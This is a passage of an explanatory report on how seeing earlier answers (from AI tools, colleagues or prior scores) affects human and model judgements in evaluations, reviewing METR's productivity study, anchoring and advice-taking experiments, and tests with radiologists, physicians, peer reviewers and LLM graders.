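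The results, from more than 800 tasks, suggested a speedup instead. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. In February 2026, METR said that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the speedup, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the data. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

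For example, suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer submits every task of the first kind but only half of the second, the estimated saving will be about 23%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the experiment's data and estimates a speedup of about 20%. Its author chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, to explore what selection might be hiding, and said the figure was not a best guess.

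Dropout after randomisation could still bias METR's study. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, and that they often did something else while an AI agent was running, which made their AI-assisted time hard to record.

METR thinks developers are reluctant mainly because they now expect more from AI, but it had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. It is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks that developers can't pick. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have less room to choose tasks that suit the condition, but even more people might refuse to take part, and an effect would be harder to detect.

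Human baselines already use fixed tasks, so baseliners are less able to withhold tasks they would rather give to an AI. They can still decline the job or quit partway, and it isn't obvious how those who remain would differ from the rest of their profession. Some may prefer working without AI because they are unusually good at it, while others may have agreed for the money and be out of practice. If evaluators had to pay METR's earlier rate of $150 an hour, three successful attempts at an eight-hour task would cost about $7,200 instead of $2,400 to $4,800, again assuming half of all attempts fail.

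## How seeing an earlier answer changes a judgement

Evaluators can't always keep people from seeing earlier outputs. Graders and estimators sometimes need to see one, and baseliners may come across one by accident. The harm depends on how far their judgements shift and whether those judgements become more or less accurate. Psychologists have studied both questions since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers, because shifts in numerical estimates are easy to measure.

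### Measuring the pull of a number

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group given 10 and 45 in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

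The anchoring index expresses this effect as the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman later added a calibration group, which estimated the same quantities without an anchor. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers so that they could pool results from different questions. An unanchored group also lets researchers tell which anchor had the larger effect. Without one, they can't rule out that people would have said 25 anyway and that only the high anchor had any effect.

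Weight of advice measures how far one person moves after seeing someone else's answer:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a maintainer thinks a bug will take 4 hours to fix, learns that a colleague estimated 10, and changes the estimate to 5.5. The weight given to the colleague's estimate is (5.5 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.25, because the maintainer moved a quarter of the way toward it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* explains that most research on advice uses this sequence of initial judgement, advice and final judgement.

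The formula doesn't work for a maintainer who saw the colleague's estimate first, because there is no initial estimate to put into it. A final answer of 5.5 hours could be a large move from 2 hours or no move at all. Asking the maintainer afterwards what they would have said doesn't help, since they already know the colleague's answer. An evaluator can still compare groups: if people who saw nothing average 4 hours and similar people who saw the 10-hour estimate average 5.5, the second group moved a quarter of the way towards that estimate on average, although nobody can tell which of its members moved.

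### Why estimates end up near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so their own partial calculation became the anchor.

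People may stop adjusting away from an earlier answer too soon because a large adjustment feels extreme, and the same adjustment feels more extreme when it is the largest one available. In one of the seven studies in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum adjustment was 6 than when it was 15.

There is also evidence against gradual adjustment. If people move away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*). Their result doesn't rule out a reluctance to give extreme answers, because people can avoid extreme answers without adjusting in steps.

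Another explanation is selective recall. To decide whether the answer is above or below the anchor, people consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Strack and Mussweiler supported this in 1997 by asking people to estimate the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. A number affected the estimates more when people had first compared it with the gate's height than when they had compared it with the gate's width. This comparison shouldn't have mattered if the number alone were affecting the estimates. On this account, a grader who hears that an essay deserves 80 out of 100 will remember its good paragraphs more easily than its bad ones.

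People may also treat the number as information about the answer. *Seeking advice* reports three experiments in which people sensibly gave more weight to advice based on a larger sample of estimates. But this can't explain the effect of the wheel of fortune, since people watched it spin. People also move towards advice that experimenters have told them is useless, even after researchers account for any deliberate use of it.

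These causes can act together, and they are hard to separate when the earlier output comes from a competent source. A maintainer who reads a colleague's estimate of 10 hours may adjust too little from it, think of reasons why the job is hard, and reasonably assume that the colleague knows something relevant. All three would raise the maintainer's estimate.

### Hindsight

An earlier output, such as a bug fix, can change a judgement even if it contains no number to act as an anchor. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He also told some of them how the event had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. All the readers then rated how likely each ending had been, given the rest of the description. Those who had been told an ending rated it as more likely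 than readers who had been told none did, whether or not it was true, an effect known as hindsight bias.

Fischhoff's participants were largely unaware of the effect. They overestimated how well they would have predicted the outcome without being told it, and how well other people had predicted it. So telling OpenAI's SWE-bench annotators to ignore the fix they had seen probably wouldn't have been enough, because they couldn't easily tell how much it had influenced their time estimates.

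### How far a person should move

People are often right to move their judgement towards an earlier answer. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for. The neighbour's price is a sensible starting point because it is relevant, but an irrelevant number should not affect the final answer at all.

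The right amount of movement depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose that neither is systematically too high or too low and that their errors are independent. Let σ₁ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the errors in the person's own estimate and σ₂ that of the errors in the advice. If the advice gets weight w, the error variance of the combined estimate is (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂². This is smallest when

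w = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

| Typical error of own estimate | Typical error of advice | Best weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 0.5 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 0.8 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 0.2 |
| 1 hour | Advice is a random number | 0 |

If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards whatever number they see, the anchoring index equals the weight they give that number. The number from the wheel of fortune should have had no weight, so 0.36 was too much. The same weight would be too small for an estimate from an equally accurate colleague, and too large for one from a colleague whose errors are typically twice as big. An evaluator who finds that people moved towards an AI's answer therefore can't call this anchoring, in the sense of unjustified movement, without knowing how accurate the AI and the people are.

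Adjusting too little toward good advice can produce a larger error than copying it. If a person's estimates are typically off by 2 hours and the advice is typically off by 1 hour, giving the advice the best weight, 0.8, reduces the typical error to 0.89 hours. Copying the advice gives an error of 1 hour, while giving it a weight of 0.3 gives 1.43 hours. Researchers call the habit of giving good advice too little weight egocentric discounting. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on advice-taking, describes it as a robust finding.

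Advice is less useful if its errors resemble the person's own. In the third row of the table, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the best weight from 0.2 to 0. The person should then ignore the advice, even though it contains information about the answer, because their own estimate already contains what is useful in it.

### What lost independence costs

Shared errors also make it less useful to average several people's judgements. If two judges are equally accurate, each with error variance σ², and their errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

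σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If two judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the error variance of their average is 0.5σ², half what it is with one judge. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.8σ², only a fifth lower than with one judge.

If each judge's score has variance σ² and any two judges' scores have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges gives a variance of 0.6σ², about the same as averaging 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges helps little, because the variance cannot fall below 0.5σ², the variance for two independent judges.

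These formulas assume that each judge's accuracy is fixed, but seeing another answer can improve it. Suppose two equally accurate graders, Ben and Ana, would make independent errors. Ben marks an essay first. Ana forms her own view, sees Ben's mark and moves halfway towards it, which is the correct weight. The error variance of her mark falls from σ² to 0.5σ². But if the evaluator averages the two final marks, Ben's original view counts for three quarters of the result and Ana's for one quarter. That average has an error variance of 0.625σ², which is worse than the 0.5σ² from averaging their original marks, even though Ana's own mark improved. The evaluator could have avoided this loss by using Ana's revised mark alone, since it already included Ben's.

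Agreement between judges who have seen the same earlier answer can also be misleading. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people are more confident in predictions based on consistent evidence, and that evidence is often consistent because it is redundant. Five graders who give similar marks after seeing the same score may look more reliable than five independent graders who disagree, even if the first group's average is less accurate.

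### Forming a view before seeing advice

Having people form their own view first is one way to preserve independence, but they may then make poor use of the advice they see afterwards. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. In their first study, 34 students saw the name of each food, gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then answered again. Another 33 students saw only a letter, such as "D", in place of each food's name, so they had to rely entirely on six estimates from people who knew what the food was.

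The students who didn't know what the food was were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who had given their own estimate first. The second group kept their original number 52.5% of the time. Advice still helped them, since their average error had been 91 before they saw it. But they gained little more from it than they could have from one other person, because the average of two randomly chosen estimates had an error of 74.

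Two further studies changed what the students knew and when they knew it. In the second study, students who could see the food's name saw the advice immediately, without first recording an estimate. In the third, students who could not see the name initially answered from the advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise their answer.

| Study | Students | Average error, name visible | Average error, name hidden | Error of the plain average of the estimates |
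|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 76.2 | 66.0 | about 55 |
| 2 | 89 | 76.0 | 66.1 | about 54 |
| 3 | 92 | 78.2 | 63.9 (66.2 after learning the name) | about 57 |

Students with the visible name did about equally badly in the first two studies, although only those in the first had written down an estimate. Writing one down therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. Knowing the question was apparently enough for people to form an opinion and favour advice that agreed with it. These were separate experiments, though, so writing down an estimate may still have a small effect.

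In all three studies, the students who weren't shown the name were more accurate but less confident than the others. When those in the third study learned what the food was, their average confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their accuracy didn't improve.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think people favour their own opinions because they know the reasons behind them and can't see other people's reasons. They doubted that anchoring on first estimates explained this, because people in the second and third studies hadn't been asked for any. They also thought a desire to look consistent was unlikely to matter much when students were answering neutral questions alone at a computer. In separate experiments, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people clung less to their initial opinions and became more accurate when they took another person's perspective.

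These results don't mean that graders would do better by ignoring the work and looking only at other people's scores. The students knew little about calories, so their own guesses deserved no more weight than anyone else's. An expert who knows more than the adviser should give the advice less weight, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge. Advice with reasons, such as an AI's report that explains each step, may also be easier to use than a bare number.

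Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, tested the order of advice more directly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, one of their five studies asked 605 people to guess the age of a person in a photograph and paid a small bonus for guesses within three years. Half saw a suggested age before they saw the photo. The others guessed first, then saw the suggestion and could revise. The researchers described the suggestion as another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually more accurate than one person's guess.

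People who saw the suggestion first trusted it less than those who guessed first, and fewer of their answers were close to it. They tended to choose a slightly higher or lower age. Rader and colleagues call this a push-away effect and also found it in classic anchoring tasks when the anchor was the median answer. In another of their studies, people who saw the advice first were also more likely to judge it unfavourably and look for further clues. Seeing a good answer can therefore push people away from it and make them less accurate. If some end up too high and others too low, the group's average may hardly change.

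A larger experiment with 1,232 people included bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw the advice before guessing stayed too close to it when it was bad and moved too far from it when it was good. People who guessed before seeing the advice were more accurate overall, but both groups did better than people who got no advice.

Guessing first also had a drawback. People followed advice that was close to their own guess but tended to ignore advice that was far from it. When the advice is the median of many guesses, a person whose guess is far from it is probably wrong, so the people who most needed the advice were the least likely to use it.

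Rader and colleagues' results favour forming a view first, while Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's seem to favour waiting until after seeing other people's opinions. But the two teams compared different things. Rader and colleagues compared showing people one suggestion before the photo with showing them the same suggestion after they had guessed. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel gave people five or six opinions, which together deserve much more weight than one, and never compared advice before a recorded estimate with advice after it. Evaluators usually have to choose whether to show one prior output before or after the person's own judgement, and Rader and colleagues' age-guessing experiments match that choice more closely.

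People who form a view before asking for advice can also pass it on to their advisers. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) argues that thinking a decision through makes people more likely to mention their own conclusion when they ask for advice. Their earlier paper, *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), found that people who do this benefit less from averaging the answers, because the advisers now share a source of error. A grader who scores an answer alone and then asks a colleague "I gave this a 60, what do you think?" does not get an independent second judgement.

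### Groups that see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied the effect of letting group members see each other's answers. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had officially registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. Between rounds, students saw the group's average answer for two of the questions, all 12 answers for another two, and no answers for the other two.

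When students saw other answers, their estimates came much closer together, but the group's average hardly became more accurate. The true answer was often near the edge of the group's range or outside it. Students also became more confident than when they saw no other answers. Lorenz and colleagues calculated the group averages on a logarithmic scale because a few very high guesses distorted the ordinary average. For the murder question, the students' first estimates had an ordinary average of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, while the true number was 198.

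Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that seeing other answers had made individual students more accurate and increased their rewards. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that individuals had improved but said that this was to be expected when estimates converge. For any group,

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

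Here, error is the squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose a task takes 5 hours and two people estimate 3 and 9. Their errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average of their estimates is 6, which has an error of 1, and the diversity is 9. If they see each other's answers and both change to 6, the average individual error falls from 10 to 1 and diversity falls from 9 to 0, but the error of their average is still 1.

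Farrell's point matters more to an evaluator who will use one person's answer than to one who will average the group, because individuals benefited from seeing the others' answers while the group average gained almost nothing. Rauhut and colleagues were more concerned about a decision-maker who hears differing opinions from a confident team of experts and assumes that the truth lies between them. Because some disagreement usually remains, the decision-maker may not notice that the experts have influenced each other.

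Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) ran a similar experiment in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. American students answered 16 questions twice. Some worked alone, while others spent 90 seconds between answers discussing each question online in groups of 8 to 10. Second answers were significantly more accurate than first answers on 75% of the questions among students who had discussions, and on none among those who worked alone. Discussion did not systematically raise confidence.

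Gürçay and colleagues concluded that the benefit of sharing information had outweighed the loss of independence. Discussion may well be more useful than numbers alone, because it lets people share reasons. But their main tests compared the errors of individual students, which we would expect to fall as estimates converge, even if the group average didn't improve. More convincing evidence of learning is that the least accurate students changed their answers more than the others on every question, while the most accurate changed theirs less on 75% of the questions.

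Whether influence improves a group's average also depends on how the first answers were distributed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and colleagues. When the first answers included some extremely high guesses, giving a few people much more influence than the rest tended to help, because it kept those guesses from dominating the average. When the first answers were more evenly spread, the group did better if everyone had similar influence.

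Estimates of task length often include a few very high values. Evaluators can limit the effect of these values by taking a geometric mean, without giving estimators a shared starting point. Showing every estimator the same AI estimate gives that estimate a large influence over the group. This could improve the group's average if the AI is more accurate than the people's combined estimate would be without it, but, as with corrected drafts, averaging won't remove an error that everyone has copied.

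## Experiments on experts who judge before or after seeing another answer

Most evidence on anchoring comes from people guessing things they know little about, such as calories or murder rates. Graders and baseliners are usually experts, so an earlier answer should influence them less, unless it comes from someone or something better at the task. Several experiments have compared experts who see another answer before judging with experts who record their own judgement first and may revise it after seeing the other answer. The second procedure is called independent-first review.

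### Radiologists with an AI tool

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and report which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The researchers used the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists who had examined the same images to decide which findings were present.

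| Measure | Saw the AI output at once | Committed first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

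The two-point gap in agreement is statistically significant (p = 0.04). It looks small partly because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so the radiologists and the AI mostly agreed that there was nothing to report.

The AI's influence is clearer for findings close to the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of the findings that the AI scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among those who committed to an answer first, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. This second group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the AI output, so their jump must come mostly from real differences between the X-rays. That leaves about 13 of the 28 points attributable to the red triangle. Because the triangle added no information to the confidence score displayed next to it, its effect is anchoring in the strict sense.

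The radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The AI was 94% accurate, better than either group, and when a radiologist and the AI disagreed, the majority of the other experts sided with the AI roughly two times in three. The low revision rate therefore does not show that these radiologists were protecting good judgements from a misleading AI.

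According to the published rates, the AI missed 18% of the 91 findings that were present, or about 16. Each radiologist who judged before seeing the AI's output reported roughly 90 findings that the AI had not flagged, so at least four in five of those reports were false alarms by the experts' majority view. All eight radiologists together withdrew only 18 of these reports. They had better reason to reject the AI's flags, only 52% of which were correct.

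On the less disputed findings, seeing the AI output immediately raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. With those figures, early exposure helps if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. But both differences are small enough to be chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because findings were so rare that a radiologist who reported none would have scored 93%.

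Fogliato and colleagues expected the provisional diagnosis to slow radiologists down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. The groups were small and individuals varied from just over one minute to more than six, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The radiologists who saw the AI output at once may also have spent longer considering it. They wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time when they reported something the AI had not flagged, compared with 6% among those who made a provisional diagnosis first. The radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, and they had no medical history and only one image per animal, so they may behave differently in practice.

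Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied laypeople in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They withheld the AI's recommendation until people asked for it, had made a first decision or had waited. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards the New XAI* that such designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, but that people also trusted the AI less. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who committed to a decision first relied less on the AI's wrong advice, but also followed less of its correct advice.

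### Physicians with a language model

Both of those studies predate the language models that now give detailed reasons for a diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if doctors judge before or after seeing an answer from such a model, a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work alongside a doctor. Seventy American physicians had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

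Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using reference works and web searches but no AI, and then pasted the case and their answers into the model. In both groups, the model could also compare the two analyses and discuss the comparison with the physician. Two physicians scored all the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The physicians who answered first averaged 75% before they saw the model's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it at the start averaged 85%. The three-point difference between the final scores has a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of order. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the model's analysis first did 8.9% better (interval 1.1%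 to 16%), although this was one of several secondary comparisons.

These physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists were. After they saw the AI analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The model alone scored about 87%, numerically higher than both groups of physicians, so moving towards its answers usually helped.

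The group that answered first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all from that group, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. People who don't follow instructions may differ from the rest in speed, so the original comparison is safer.

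The order also changed what the model wrote. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. Physicians who committed first therefore formed their own diagnoses independently, but got a second opinion that partly repeated them. This may explain some of the advantage of seeing the AI analysis early. It also means that the trial does not isolate the effect of order on the physicians, because the model's analysis differed too.

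*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians, not individuals. With so few sessions, chance differences between the groups are more likely than if the same number of physicians had been randomised individually.

### When the advice is often wrong

The AI was usually right in both medical experiments, which favours seeing its output early. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) made the AI's advice misleading half the time. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to answer before seeing the advice, to see it from the start, or to work without AI.

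Trainees in the two AI groups read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random.

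When the advice was misleading, 53.5% of final answers were correct among trainees who had answered first, compared with 37.3% among those who saw the advice from the start. The first group did about as well as trainees who had no AI, while the second did worse. When the advice was correct, the two groups got 65.2% and 66.2% of answers right. The trainees who answered first still took the advice into account, as correct advice changed 19.5% of their answers from wrong to right and misleading advice changed 10.3% from right to wrong.

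If answering first gains 16 points when the advice is wrong and loses one point when it is right, it would help on average unless the AI is right at least 94% of the time. But the loss is uncertain, and the confidence interval would also fit a loss of about 12 points. Answering first would then help on average only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. Yan wrote the misleading advice to sound professional, and real AI mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Trainees are also still learning to make these judgements.

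The benefit of judging first is harder to find when the other answer is rarely wrong. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked laypeople whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of three experiments, people saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own first answer. They followed it less often than people who saw it together with the photographs, but the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

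### Reviewers who revise their own scores

Independent-first review is also risky because people may anchor on their own first answer. The radiologists made few revisions, which is consistent with anchoring, but distrust of the AI could also explain it. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to give people new information that clearly shows their first judgement is out of date.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, created this situation with a fake computer-science paper and 108 researchers, most of them PhD students. The fake paper presented its main result in an animated graph. Half the researchers saw the animation, which showed a substantial improvement over the existing method. The others saw only its first frame, where the improvement was tiny. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to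 discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews.

The study tested carefully for anchoring. The fictional authors hadn't caused the fault, so reviewers had no reason to mark the paper down for it after the correction. Both halves of the group ended up with the same paper. The researchers also told everyone that the study was about new types of media, so reviewers had no reason to suspect it was testing whether they would change their minds.

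| Average score | Before correction | After correction | Saw only the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation, or how well the evidence supports the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues compared the groups using a statistic called A, the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer who saw only the correct version gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer who had revised their score, with ties counting as half. Anchoring on a low first score would raise A above 0.5. For the overall scores, A was 0.50 (p = 0.61), so they detected no anchoring.

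The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes 0.59, the value of A before the correction. The anchoring effect could therefore be as large as the whole difference that the faulty graph made to the overall scores. The interval rules out only a larger effect, which would have been surprising anyway.

Liu and colleagues' experiment also had too few participants to reliably detect a gap as large as the faulty graph's effect. The graph had lowered overall scores by about 0.5 points, but given how much the scores varied, comparing the averages of two groups of 54 would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7. They had planned to detect a gap of 0.25, but their reviewers disagreed more than the conference reviewers whose scores they had used for planning.

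The evaluation scores are more informative because the graph affected them more. A was 0.64 before the correction and 0.49 (interval 0.38 to 0.59) afterwards. These results fit poorly with reviewers staying near their original scores, but a mild pull toward those scores is still possible. Among the 26 reviewers with low confidence in their assessments, revised overall scores were lower than the comparison group's, but each group had only 13 reviewers and the difference may be due to chance.

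Counting revisions is a poor way to measure anchoring, because reviewers can have good reasons to keep their scores. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction changed their overall score, and 28 changed no score at all, but many may have thought that one better result did not justify a higher score. Reviewers at real conferences also often keep their scores after reading the authors' reply. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2016, reviewers changed the score in 9.8% of reviews, but some of the replies were presumably unconvincing.

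Reviewers can change their scores more often after seeing other people's scores than after seeing a paper's results improve. In *Social influence among experts*, which Liu and colleagues cite, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) showed reviewers scores attributed to other, fictitious reviewers, and 47% changed their own. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 28% changed their overall score after the paper's main result had improved considerably.

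The two experiments used different reviewers, material and scales, so they don't show that reviewers care more about colleagues' opinions than about evidence. The percentages also don't measure how much reviewers changed their scores. But the reviewers who saw fictitious scores learned nothing new about the work, so their changes could only have made the scores more accurate by luck. Changing their scores may still have been reasonable, since they believed that real colleagues had read the same work. This kind of influence may also depend on the setting. A randomised trial by Stelmakh and colleagues (2020) at the ICML machine-learning conference looked for herding in reviewers' discussions and found no evidence of it.

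### Fingerprints and exam scripts

In fingerprint work, a second examiner often checks the first one's conclusion. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave one group of fingerprint specialists only the prints. A second group also received a report that suggested conclusions, and a third received conclusions and case information from an internationally known expert. Specialists in the second and third groups reached fewer definite conclusions, and fewer wrong ones, than those who had only the prints. Laypeople in a similar experiment were more inclined to follow wrong suggestions.

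If seeing another answer makes experts more cautious, that is still an effect of exposure. When a specialist calls a clear match inconclusive after reading a colleague's report, the error count doesn't rise, but the investigators lose useful evidence. An evaluator who counted only wrong answers would miss this effect.

Exams are often marked a second time to find out how far two examiners agree. Murphy (1979) compared second marks given when the first examiner's marks were left on the scripts with those given when the first marks had been removed. The second marks were closer to the first when the first were visible, so leaving them on the scripts makes marking look more reliable than it is.

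### Model graders shown random scores

Model graders often see earlier scores too, for example when software sends a revised answer back for grading with its history attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this matters with eight models and 20 fixed texts. Each model graded each text many times on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. There were three conditions:

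- The model received only the task, the text and the grading criteria.
- The prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99.

The text was identical in every condition and the score was random, so neither should have affected the grade. Seven of the eight models nevertheless gave lower grades on average in the third condition than in the first. These are the results for six of them:

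| Model grader | Change in average grade | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | no clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no clear change | no clear change |

A shift of less than half a point can matter a lot when many answers are close to the pass mark, as it did for GPT-4.1. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they differ so much that it is hard to predict how current ones would behave. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the smallest Llama model shifted by 0.25 points while the two larger ones hardly shifted.

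Kapetanovic and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the earlier score from the effects of the revision label and attempt number. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average grade of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full history. The label alone therefore accounts for 0.20 of the drop, and the attempt number and score together account for the other 0.44. A prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number would help show how much the score itself contributed.

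On that text, it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have reacted to being told that the work had previously fallen short, rather than to the size of the shortfall. On a summary, by contrast, GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, comparable to the anchoring index of 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the study can't show whether a high one would have raised grades.

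Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the history did not reduce the drop on the summary, which was 0.43 points with the normal prompt and 0.46 with this warning. The drop was 0.63 points when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis. The warning worked better when the same model sorted marketing messages into three categories, from compliant to prohibited. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy on 219 messages from 76% to 68% with the normal prompt, but accuracy with the warning was 74% with or without the label.

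GPT-4.1 also corrected fewer existing mistakes when it saw earlier labels. On another 222 messages, which an older system had misclassified, it corrected 22% of the errors when it worked from the message alone and 11% when it saw the old label. A model grader that checks another model's work may therefore miss errors it would have caught by grading independently.

### Why the results differ

Nobody has varied the likely causes one at a time, so explanations for these differences are partly guesswork. Much of the difference in how often experts revise probably comes from how good the other answer is and how good they believe it to be. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing an AI's recommendation. They accepted it in 79% of the 499 cases where it contradicted them, compared with about 5% for the veterinary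 radiologists.

The ear clinicians had good reason to accept the AI's recommendation, because their final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they did. Only about half of the flags the radiologists saw were correct. The clinicians also had one main diagnosis to reconsider for each image, while the radiologists had 33 findings and may not have wanted to go through them again. Because every ear clinician answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, the study can't show what would have happened if they had seen it at the start.

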